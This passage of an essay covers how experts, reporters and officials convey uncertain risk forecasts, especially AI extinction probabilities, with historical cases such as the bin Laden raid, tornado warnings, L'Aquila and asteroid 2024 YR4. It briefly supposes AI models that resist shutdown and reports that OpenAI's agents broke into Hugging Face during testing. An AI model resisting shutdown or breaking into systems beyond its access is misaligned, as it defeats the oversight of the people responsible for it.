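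His argument is weaker for AI than for climate change. It works when the communicator has good grounds for a conclusion that people would wrongly reject if they knew more. Climate scientists had such grounds, but nobody has them for a particular probability of extinction from AI, so people who trust a researcher's 20% less after learning how it was reached may be right to do so. John's point about sincerity is harder to dismiss. If scientists should state only what meets their field's standards, Hubinger should have kept his personal "more than 10%" to himself. The public would then have known less about what the people building AI expect from it, which seems a serious loss when the field has no agreed finding to offer instead.

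### Rewriting a claim of 50%

John is right that nobody can disclose everything. A news bulletin may allow 25 words, and someone has to choose what goes in them. Suppose the researcher in the earlier invented example tells an interviewer that there is a 50% chance of extinction if people lose control of a superhuman AI system. The headline leaves out that condition and reads "There is a 50% chance AI kills everyone".

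Before rewriting the sentence, someone has to ask her what it was supposed to mean. If she had said 50% only because she had no idea, the right correction would be "I don't know", and no choice of format could improve on that. In this case her answers are more useful:

- The event is the death of every human being, because of AI.
- The deadline is 2050, which she had never mentioned because nobody asked.
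- Her overall figure is 20%, or 25% if companies build the system by 2040.
- The basis is her own judgement, from theoretical arguments and laboratory tests of current models. She has low confidence in it.
- If independent tests showed that companies could reliably shut down a model that resisted, she would lower the chance of losing control of such a system from 50% to 20%, and her overall figure would fall in proportion, to 8%. If AI systems began improving themselves faster than anyone could test them, she would raise it to 75%, and the overall figure would rise to 30%.

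The last item also gives a range, 8% to 30%. This range describes how far foreseeable evidence would move her estimate, and she should say so. The range around an unemployment figure is different because it probably contains a true number, which statisticians could find by counting everyone. Extinction will either happen or not, so there is no true percentage to find.

A note to a minister has room for all of this:

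> Dr A estimates a 20% chance that AI will cause the death of every human being by 2050. This allows for the possibility that companies never build a superhuman AI system; if they build one by 2040, she puts the chance at 25%. The 20% figure is her own judgement, based on theoretical arguments and laboratory tests. She has low confidence in it, and other researchers give figures from below 1% to above 90%. She would lower her estimate to about 8% if independent tests showed that companies could reliably shut down a model that resisted, and raise it to about 30% if AI systems began improving themselves faster than people could test them.

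A newspaper paragraph has to be about half as long:

> Dr A, who studies AI safety, thinks there is about a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050. She calls this a personal judgement and says new evidence could move it to between 8% and 30%. She would lower it if tests showed that companies could reliably shut down an AI that resisted. Other researchers give much lower or higher figures.

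For a broadcast, one sentence has to do:

> One AI researcher's best guess is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050, though other experts put it much lower or higher.

| Element | Ministerial note | Newspaper paragraph | Broadcast sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and date | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Condition | 25% if companies build the system | Dropped | Dropped |
| Range | The two ends, each with its cause | 8% to 30% | Dropped |
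| Basis | Judgement, arguments and tests, low confidence | Personal judgement | "Best guess" |
| What would change it | Two findings | One finding | Dropped |
| Disagreement | Kept, with figures | Kept | Kept |

The condition is the first detail to cut when shortening the forecast, because the overall figure already takes it into account, so a reader who never hears about it is not misled. A minister does need the condition, since a government might be able to stop companies from building the system. Every version needs the date, because without it a listener can't tell whether the danger is expected next year or next century.

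The broadcast sentence also has to stay accurate when shortened further. Cutting it at the comma leaves "One AI researcher's best guess is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050", which is still accurate. If the sentence opened with the number and ended with "according to one researcher's best guess", the same cut would remove its most important qualification.

### Four alternatives to a bare number

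Valentine suggests four ways for a researcher to avoid giving a bare "20%". They differ in how precise they are and in how well they stand up to being shortened:

| What the speaker does | Precision | What a short quotation would probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that there are no good models, then gives 20% if forced | High | "20%" |
| Says "a small but serious chance" | Low | The whole phrase |
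| Quotes the median from a survey of researchers | High, but about other people's beliefs | The median, perhaps as the speaker's own view |
| Declines to give a figure, but calls the risk far too high | Very low | "Way, way too high" |

The full explanation is the most informative, but Valentine says people who quote it usually leave out the caveats. "A small but serious chance" is quoted whole because it has no caveats to cut. Like "a small probability", it also draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen. But one listener will take it to mean 1% and another 20%, and "serious" may describe the size of the harm or of the chance.

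A survey median misleads when part of the question is left out, as when a reporter presents AI Impacts' 5% as a figure for extinction alone. A researcher who puts the risk at 20% but quotes the 5% also gives listeners reason to think she is less worried than she is, so she is underclaiming unless she adds her own view.

Declining to give a figure would convey quite a lot in a headline, although Valentine thinks it conveys hardly anything. "AI researcher calls risk of extinction 'way, way too high'" sounds at least as alarming as 20%, and gives a sceptic nothing specific to dispute. It is the least precise of the four and the most alarming.

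The explanation is still the best choice if the speaker can make it short enough. "My best guess is 20%" puts the main caveat in the same clause as the number, which should make the caveat harder to drop, though not impossible. Hubinger put "I personally think" directly before his figure. Of the ten retellings compared earlier, nine kept the probability but only four said it was a personal judgement. Those ten aren't a random sample, since most were included because they changed something, but they suggest that a caveat needs to be part of the phrase a reporter wants to quote. For example, "a 20% guess" would be harder to trim than "I personally think it is 20%".

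## How policymakers use uncertain warnings

A minister who reads that a researcher's best guess is 20% still has to decide what to do. Intelligence agencies have long experience of this problem, because governments have to act on their uncertain warnings. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a report that gives the US intelligence agencies' joint view, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility".

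Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the sentence, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, so they had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on what it meant. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, which deliberately left the odds open, the board's sentence did so by accident.

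Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of five terms:

| Term | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

The table works badly for catastrophes. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% would have to write that AI will "almost certainly not" kill everyone, which sounds reassuring. The table has no term for 15% or 1%.

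Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events whose chances analysts could not estimate, and hoped it would prompt officials to make contingency plans. He wanted people to stop writing "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". His synonyms for "possible" include "may", so in his vocabulary "AI may kill everyone" would be a proper way to say that the danger is real and nobody can give the odds. But he warned that readers stop noticing the word if analysts also use it for trivial things.

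Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought his table gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. Kent admitted this and gave up on an agreed vocabulary. A survey at the CIA gave both sides some support. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

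The agencies later adopted standard terms, and by 2007 National Intelligence Estimates used seven, evenly spaced from "remote" to "almost certainly". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, object that "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million, which call for very different policies when the event is a nuclear attack. Verbal terms also discard some of what forecasters know. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to match common verbal terms, including those the agencies recommend, and found that the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

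### The search for bin Laden

A president may not find numerical odds useful. In spring 2011, Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, might be living. According to Time's *How It Went Down*, a CIA team had been 60% confident by December 2010 that bin Laden was living there, but most ways of learning more also made him more likely to notice and flee.

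At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%. Most people said about 80%, the senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. They had all seen the same intelligence. According to the journalist Mark Bowden, whom Wei quotes in *Real life probability quiz*, Morell told Obama that the differences came from experience. Analysts who had successfully tracked al-Qaeda for the past five years were very confident. Morell was less confident because he had worked on the mistaken finding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and he said the evidence for those weapons had been much stronger than the evidence that bin Laden was there.

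Obama summed up the odds by saying, "This is 50-50. Look guys, this is a flip of the coin." He later complained that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, as WUSF (2014) reported.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think his figure was too low. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally believable, their average is 69%. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so it arguably deserved less weight, and the other three average 78%. They argue that a range adds nothing to a single figure when someone has to act immediately. If one urn contains 40% red marbles and another 80%, and nobody can tell them apart, the chance of drawing red from an urn picked at random is 60%. Anyone who bets as if the chance were lower is assuming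 that the 40% urn is more likely to be picked.

A single figure does lose information about whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have had the analysts give Obama one probability and a statement of its responsiveness, meaning how far new evidence might move it within a set time. (A responsive estimate is one with low resilience.) They imagined three reports he could have received, all of which put the chance at 70%:

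| Evidence expected within a month | What analysts might then believe | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | Very little |
| Minor | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) | Some |
| Possibly decisive | 100% (a 35% chance), 70% (50%) or 0% (15%) | Most |

Neither Obama's "50-50" nor the list of figures his advisers gave him would have told him which of these he faced.

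Averaging also goes wrong if the advisers have seen different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives 84%. A minister who consults a cybersecurity expert and a biologist about AI could make the same mistake by averaging their estimates.

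In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay argues that Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. People often use "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know", and Obama's explanation on television, that nobody could say definitively, fits this reading well. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, since a president willing to launch the raid at 50% would also have launched it at 69%. The lower figure would have changed the outcome only if he had required a probability of, say, 60% before launching.

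### Overconfident officials

Obama may also have been right to adjust his advisers' figures towards 50%. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 probability judgements from 1,894 military and civilian security officials from over forty countries. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. About 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgement. They were especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training noticeably reduced their overconfidence.

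These were quick answers to survey questions, whereas the CIA team had studied the compound for months. Friedman notes that an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the forecasts too cautious. So a president can't simply treat every 90% estimate as 58%. But when any expert gives a confident estimate, including an estimate that AI is safe, an official has reason to ask how that expert's earlier 90% judgements turned out.

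Many in the intelligence world fear that numbers make this problem worse, because a percentage looks scientific and may make leaders too willing to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials and on members of the public recruited online. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local forces. Some saw the odds in words, such as "likely", and others saw the equivalent number, such as 65%. Participants then rated their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

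Stating the odds in numbers instead of words did not increase support for action. Among 199 officials who read only about a hostage rescue with middling odds, average support for the mission was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. In the main group of 208 officials, support across all the scenarios was only 0.10 lower with numbers, which could easily be chance. But when those officials read the same version of the hostage rescue, support was 0.92 lower with numbers, close to the 0.81 drop in the other group. The effect on officials therefore looks real for that scenario and doubtful for the rest. One possible reason for the drop is that "likely" lets readers imagine odds better than 65%.

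It is unclear how this applies to warnings about AI. In these scenarios, acting was the risky choice, and a number made people more careful. A government that receives a warning can take a risk either by acting or by doing nothing. A minister who reads "20%" instead of "a real danger" could become warier of the technology, or warier of passing an expensive law because 20% looks small. In either case, her wish for more information would delay the law.

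The experiments gave more support to another worry, that using numbers makes officials more overconfident when they produce estimates themselves. This effect was strongest among officials who were poor at estimating. It may therefore be riskier to have untrained advisers write numerical estimates than to have ministers read them.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The simple threshold for a precaution, *C*/*L* (its cost divided by the loss), assumes that it fully prevents the loss. Suppose a measure against a catastrophe removes only a fraction *r* of the risk. Without it, the expected loss is *pL*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe. With it, the government pays *C* and still faces an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The measure is cheaper overall when

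*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

Take a catastrophe 200 times as bad as the cost of the measure, so *L* = 200*C*. If the measure removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1/(0.1 × 200) = 5%. If it removes a fortieth (*r* = 0.025), the threshold is 20%. The listener in the earlier example began with a 10% chance that a system was dangerous, and ended at 14% after a warning from a firm that gains from alarm or at 47% after one from an independent tester. If "dangerous" means that the system would cause the catastrophe, the rule gives these decisions:

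| Who gave the warning | Listener's probability | Measure removes 10% of the risk | Measure removes 2.5% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | Act | Don't act |
| Firm that gains from alarm | 14% | Act | Don't act |
| Independent tester | 47% | Act | Act |

With the more effective measure, the listener should act no matter who gave the warning, and should have acted even before hearing it, so a long argument about the firm's motives would be a waste of time. Whether the listener should take the weaker measure depends on who gave the warning.

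A more sceptical official, who starts at 1%, would reach about 1.5% after the firm's warning and 7.5% after the tester's, so even at the 5% threshold this official's decision depends on who gives the warning. The credibility of a warning therefore matters most for people whose probability is already near the threshold for the measure under discussion, and those people differ from one measure to the next.

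Estimating *r* may be harder than estimating *p*. A national pause on training large AI systems might remove very little of the risk if companies abroad carried on, and much more if other governments joined in. *C* has to include what people lose when the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, arrive later. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

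Because the rule multiplies the probability by the loss, a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small. Someone could claim that a new video game has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending civilisation, and the rule would recommend a ban if the loss were big enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice.

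The problem is milder if officials count only people alive now. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people saves 8 lives on average. A government that would spend $10 million to prevent one death should then spend up to $80 million to remove that risk. If officials also count the trillions of people who might live in future, the sum can grow without clear limit.

When a probability is tiny, it is also impossible to tell whether a measure would raise or lower it. Banning the video game might prevent the disaster, or it might drive the programmers into something worse, and at one in a trillion no evidence favours either outcome. Because *r* could be negative, an official who ignores such claims isn't being careless.

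Most people who warn about AI don't base their case on a tiny chance of disaster. Homeowners insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance in any year, so a 5% or 10% chance of extinction would be far too large to dismiss as tiny. The objection to acting on tiny chances does apply to anyone who says governments should halt AI even if the chance of disaster is one in a million. Critics can also reply that a claimed 10% has no more evidence behind it than a claimed one in a trillion, but that disputes the evidence for the number, not its size.

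### Reasons that citizens can examine

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor turn that objection into a principle of government. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who publishes odds for a horse race, an official who restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes them an explanation, and the forecaster has to supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts for their own purposes.

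The demand for justification is strongest when a measure imposes a large burden that falls unevenly. One example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, so that anyone can download and modify them. The people and companies who would benefit from open models would have to give up those benefits for everyone else's sake, because of a danger that nobody can demonstrate to them. Obama couldn't explain his estimate to the public before the bin Laden raid either, but the raid was easier to justify in this respect because it didn't restrict what Americans were allowed to do.

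Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. A critic could reply that their objection to estimates of the risk applies equally to the near-zero estimate that would make it safe to let companies continue. A government that does nothing lets those companies expose everyone to a risk that many citizens haven't accepted. The dispute is then about whether a state needs better reasons to restrict people than to leave them exposed to risks created by others. Liberals have usually thought that it does, but governments also stop factories from releasing chemicals before anyone has proved how many people the chemicals would kill.

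Officials can avoid some of this dispute by choosing measures that don't depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction, such as California's law on independent assessment. METR has published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Legislators who privately worry about extinction can cite that incident alone to justify requiring companies to monitor such tests properly.

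### Official reactions in 2026

Governments responded very differently to the same warnings in September 2026. Veiga reported that on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but acknowledged that some regulation was necessary. His administration had at first been reluctant to regulate AI but had since become keener to reduce cybersecurity risks. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had warned at a conference in July that AI must not escape human control.

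*Zašto nam tech divovi govore da će nas AI sve pobiti?*, 24sata's AI-assisted Croatian summary of a Guardian analysis, contrasts Trump with the British minister Louise Haigh. Trump called fears about AI a fraud and said the only control it needed was a strong and intelligent president. Haigh said governments had to listen to the experts' warnings. In the same article, David Sacks, who had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking a regulatory advantage, says a company that demands the rules it prefers will seem to be blackmailing the public.

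These statements mix judgements about the messenger with judgements about policy. Calling the fears a fraud is a claim about the people who voice them. Saying that a capable president is enough control implies that further rules would remove little of the risk, which is a claim about policy. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. Haigh's remark expresses trust in the experts but doesn't commit the British government to any measure. A minister can listen to a warning and still decide that every proposed response costs too much.

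The threshold rule helps to sort such remarks:

| What an official might say | What the official doubts | What evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| "They're just trying to sell it" | The messenger | The same warning from testers with nothing to sell |
| "Machines will never be able to do that" | The danger itself, whoever describes it | Tests of what current systems can do, and how fast they improve |
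| "China would carry on anyway" | The fraction of the risk that the measure removes | Whether other governments would accept inspections |
| "It would cost us too many jobs" | That the measure is worth its cost | Estimates of the income and medical progress lost |

An interviewer could separate doubts about the messenger from other objections by asking whether the official would support the measure if an independent tester gave the same warning. An official who says yes is discounting the company, while one who says no has some other objection, which further proof of the company's sincerity won't change. If that official also thinks the measure would remove less than 0.5% of the risk in the earlier example, where the catastrophe is 200 times as bad as the measure's cost, even certainty of disaster wouldn't justify it. An interviewer could also ask supporters whether different odds would change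 their minds. For example, Senator Sanders cites Hinton's estimate of 10–20% in favour of a ban on superintelligence. Would he still want the ban if Hinton said 1%?

Altman and Amodei took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. Whatever their motives, it makes sense to bring this kind of warning to a group of governments, because a precaution reduces the risk more when many countries adopt it than when only one does. But speaking there doesn't make the executives more credible, since a diplomat who suspects them of salesmanship still has the same reasons to.

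Governments can also use the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which doesn't depend on any company's word. The report doesn't reduce its experts' disagreement about loss of control to one probability. It separates what researchers have observed, such as early signs of some relevant abilities, from what remains "unusually ambiguous", including how likely the danger is. Kent would have recognised this as a careful way to say "possible" about a danger that is important enough to plan for but whose odds the writers can't honestly give.

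Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument is a reason for experts to give a probability, because without one each government will supply its own, as readers of the phrase "serious possibility" did in 1951. But a single average of the experts' estimates would hide their disagreement, which officials need to know about.

The experts could instead state how many of them put the probability above the threshold for a given measure. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers that Hanania describes, the median estimate was 10%, so at least half of the estimates were above 5% and at least half were below 20%. A minister could use that to defend the more effective measure in the earlier example, though not the weaker one, without claiming to know the true probability. She would still have to explain why the researchers' guesses deserve any weight.

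## What happens to credibility after false alarms and missed disasters

A false alarm is a warning after which the predicted harm does not occur, so most honest warnings of unlikely events will be false alarms. If a minister spends money to prepare for a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening, nine times out of ten there will be no disaster. She will then have to justify the spending, and the researcher who gave her the figure will face similar questions.

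How much a non-event should count against the researcher depends on the probabilities that she and a rival gave it. She gave it 90%. A rival who said there was no risk gave it 100%, so the non-event favours him by only 1 to 0.9. The last column below shows the belief of a listener who at first thought the two equally likely to be right.

| What happened | Ratio in favour of the rival who said zero | Belief that the rival is right |
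|---|---|---|
| One warning of 10%, no disaster | 1 to 0.9 | 53% |
| One warning of 50%, no disaster | 1 to 0.5 | 67% |
| Ten independent warnings of 10%, no disaster | 1 to 0.35 | 74% |

The last ratio comes from 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. It would take 29 such warnings in a row, each about a separate danger and none followed by a disaster, to favour the rival by more than 20 to 1. Someone who repeats a warning about the same event ten times has made only one forecast, so the ratio stays at 1 to 0.9. A single disaster would refute the rival, because he said it couldn't happen.

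### Why audiences judge more harshly

Few listeners do this calculation. Many forget the number and remember only that an expert predicted a disaster. Once the date has passed safely, hindsight bias also makes the outcome seem more obvious than it was. And people can see what they gave up for a precaution, but not the disasters it may have prevented.

Some harshness is reasonable, because a false alarm is also evidence about the speaker's motives. In the earlier example of 2,000 firms, a warning raised the listener's probability that the firm gains from alarm from 50% to 88%. If the listener then learns that the system was safe, the probability rises to 92%, because 540 of the 585 warnings about safe systems came from firms that gain from alarm. The warning itself therefore did most of the damage to the firm's reputation. A year without a disaster should do less harm than proof of safety,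 since a dangerous system can also go a year without causing one.

### Frost warnings in the laboratory

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, villagers ignore a true warning after too many false ones. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested for this effect in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Each night, participants saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, then decided whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), details what appears to be the same experiment.

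The analysis covered 354 students, who each made 60 decisions. Salting cost $1,000 in imaginary money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. The chance of frost at which the computer recommended salt varied between groups. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the chance of frost. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

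| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Trust, advice only (1–6) | Trust, advice and probability (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust tended to be higher when there were fewer false alarms, though it was low in every group. Among students who saw only the advice, a false-alarm rate of 60% rather than 64% made no clear difference to their trust, how often they followed the advice or the quality of their decisions. Showing the probability of frost helped more. With the 20% computer, it reduced the average expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for following every recommendation. Students also followed the advice more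 often, but the rise in their trust could have been due to chance.

The students learned after every decision whether they had been right, and in every group more than half of the computer's recommendations to salt were false alarms. The results therefore don't show what happens when false alarms are rare, or when people wait years to learn whether they were right.

They do show that a good adviser can raise mostly false alarms. The computer that advised salt at 20% gave the most profitable advice, although nearly two in three of its warnings were false. The share of false alarms can be much higher for a catastrophe. If the loss is 200 times the cost of a precaution that fully prevents it, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.5%. An adviser who estimated probabilities perfectly and gave warnings at exactly 0.5% would raise 199 false alarms for every real one.

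### Tornado warnings

Real tornado warnings are false more often than the advice in LeClerc's experiment. *False alarms and close calls* reports that 76% of American tornado warnings were false in 2003. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that the public's definitions of a false alarm vary widely. For example, a family that sees a tornado pass just outside the warned area may not consider the warning false.

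Researchers disagree about whether false alarms lead to more deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12–29%. But forecasters who cut false alarms will usually miss more tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other.

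Surveys of what people do give conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false-alarm rate in a county predicted whether people took protective action, but did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that the actual rate did not predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice the false ones and act on the rest.

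It is unclear how a local false-alarm rate could influence people who don't know it. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects behaviour. The evidence of an effect on trust is more direct. Trainor and colleagues report that *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed events to trust in the Weather Service, and linked that trust to how people said they would respond to future warnings.

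Forecasters might be able to limit the damage by explaining their false alarms. LeClerc cites earlier research in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause. But Trainor and colleagues note that nobody routinely tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why.

### When an "unlikely" event happens

A speaker can also lose credibility by giving a low probability to something that then happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, had 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of whether lava would travel 3.5 km from a volcano. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that it had a "20% likelihood", and others saw the word and the number together. All the participants then learned that the lava had gone that far.

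The volcanologist's credibility fell in every group, most after "unlikely" and least after "20% likelihood". Adding the number in brackets after the word preserved less credibility than giving the number alone. In a second experiment, about a flood and a forest fire, a range of 10–30% preserved credibility as well as a single figure. But the wording made no clear difference to decisions about evacuation or insurance in these two experiments.

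The researchers' explanation is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so the speaker seems contradicted when it does happen. An earlier study by the same team, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, also tested forecasts of a "likely" event that did not happen, and found that numbers had no advantage over words in that case. So stating a number may protect the credibility of an AI company that calls a disaster improbable if the disaster then happens, but there is less reason to think it would protect a campaigner who calls a disaster probable if it does not.

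Some loss of credibility is justified even when the speaker gave a probability. If one expert gave an event a 20% chance, another gave it 80%, and it happens, the outcome favours the second expert by 4 to 1.

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford soon announced a plan to vaccinate every American, citing a "very real possibility" of an epidemic. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

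Vaccinating people made the false alarm much more damaging, because the vaccine harmed identifiable people and the epidemic that might have justified that harm never came. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme at the government's request, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Officials who say in advance what would make them stop can later present stopping as part of the plan.

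### L'Aquila in 2009

For months before April 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Such a swarm raises the chance of a large earthquake, but the chance remains small. On 31 March, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives said that some victims had stayed indoors because officials had reassured them, when they would normally have gone outside after a tremor.

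In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case concerned how they had assessed the risk and reassured the public, although many news reports claimed that the scientists' crime was failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists, upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths, and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals and his conviction in 2015.

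The only conviction that stood was therefore for reassuring people. An earthquake could prove that reassurance wrong, whereas it would not have disproved a statement that the risk had risen but was still small.

### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before January 2000, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had never been real.

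The Y2K warning was that systems would fail unless someone repaired them. Suppose a programmer saw a 50% chance of serious failures without repairs and a 1% chance with them, while a rival saw no chance either way. Once the repairs were complete, the programmer expected a quiet New Year with 99% probability and the rival with 100%. The quiet New Year therefore favoured the rival only very slightly, and it was almost no evidence about whether the 50% was right.

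Systems that nobody had repaired properly were better evidence. Sceptics pointed out that countries which spent far less, such as Italy, also avoided serious trouble, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages after the date change and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

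Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning on January 29, 2025. The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4* reports that the probability of the asteroid hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1% before astronomers ruled out that impact.

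As EarthSky explains, astronomers had only a few early observations, so they could only narrow the asteroid's future position to a wide region that included the Earth. An invented example shows why the estimated chance of impact rose and then collapsed. The Earth is about 13,000 km across. If the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.3 million km long that crosses the Earth, the chance of an impact is about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If more observations shorten the line until it no longer reaches the Earth, the chance falls to zero.

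Astronomers couldn't have known that the estimate would rise to 3.1%. If they had, they should have given that figure from the start. An honest estimate of 1% has at most about a 32% chance of ever reaching 3.1%, because 32% of 3.1% is about 1%. But astronomers had explained in January 2025 that such estimates can rise before they drop to zero. Anyone who heard this had a reason to attribute the later drop to better measurements instead of seeing it as an admission of error.

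The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that it will miss the Moon in 2032 by 22,900 km, give or take 800 km. The new orbit also rules out a collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

### How far these cases apply to AI

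A researcher who warns about AI can explain in advance what would change her estimate, as the astronomers did. But nobody can measure the route to an AI catastrophe the way astronomers measure an orbit, so her estimate may never fall to zero, even if the danger isn't real.

A warning of extinction gets only one test, whereas a frost forecaster can build up a record in one winter. Survival to September 2036 would barely count against Hubinger if he meant a probability little higher than 10%, and nobody can calculate how much it would count against Coxon, who gave no probability. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned misleading news and spam, so it is a poor guide to warnings of extinction, though critics sometimes treat it as an earlier false alarm.

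A speaker can also move the predicted date. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2036. If 2030 passes safely and she has learned nothing else, her figure for 2036 should fall to 20/90, or about 22%. If she still says 30%, she has become more worried and should explain why. Giving several dates at the start makes it harder to change one without anyone noticing. But a moving date isn't always an evasion, because someone who thinks the risk is a constant 1% a year will always put the chance over the next ten years at about 10%.

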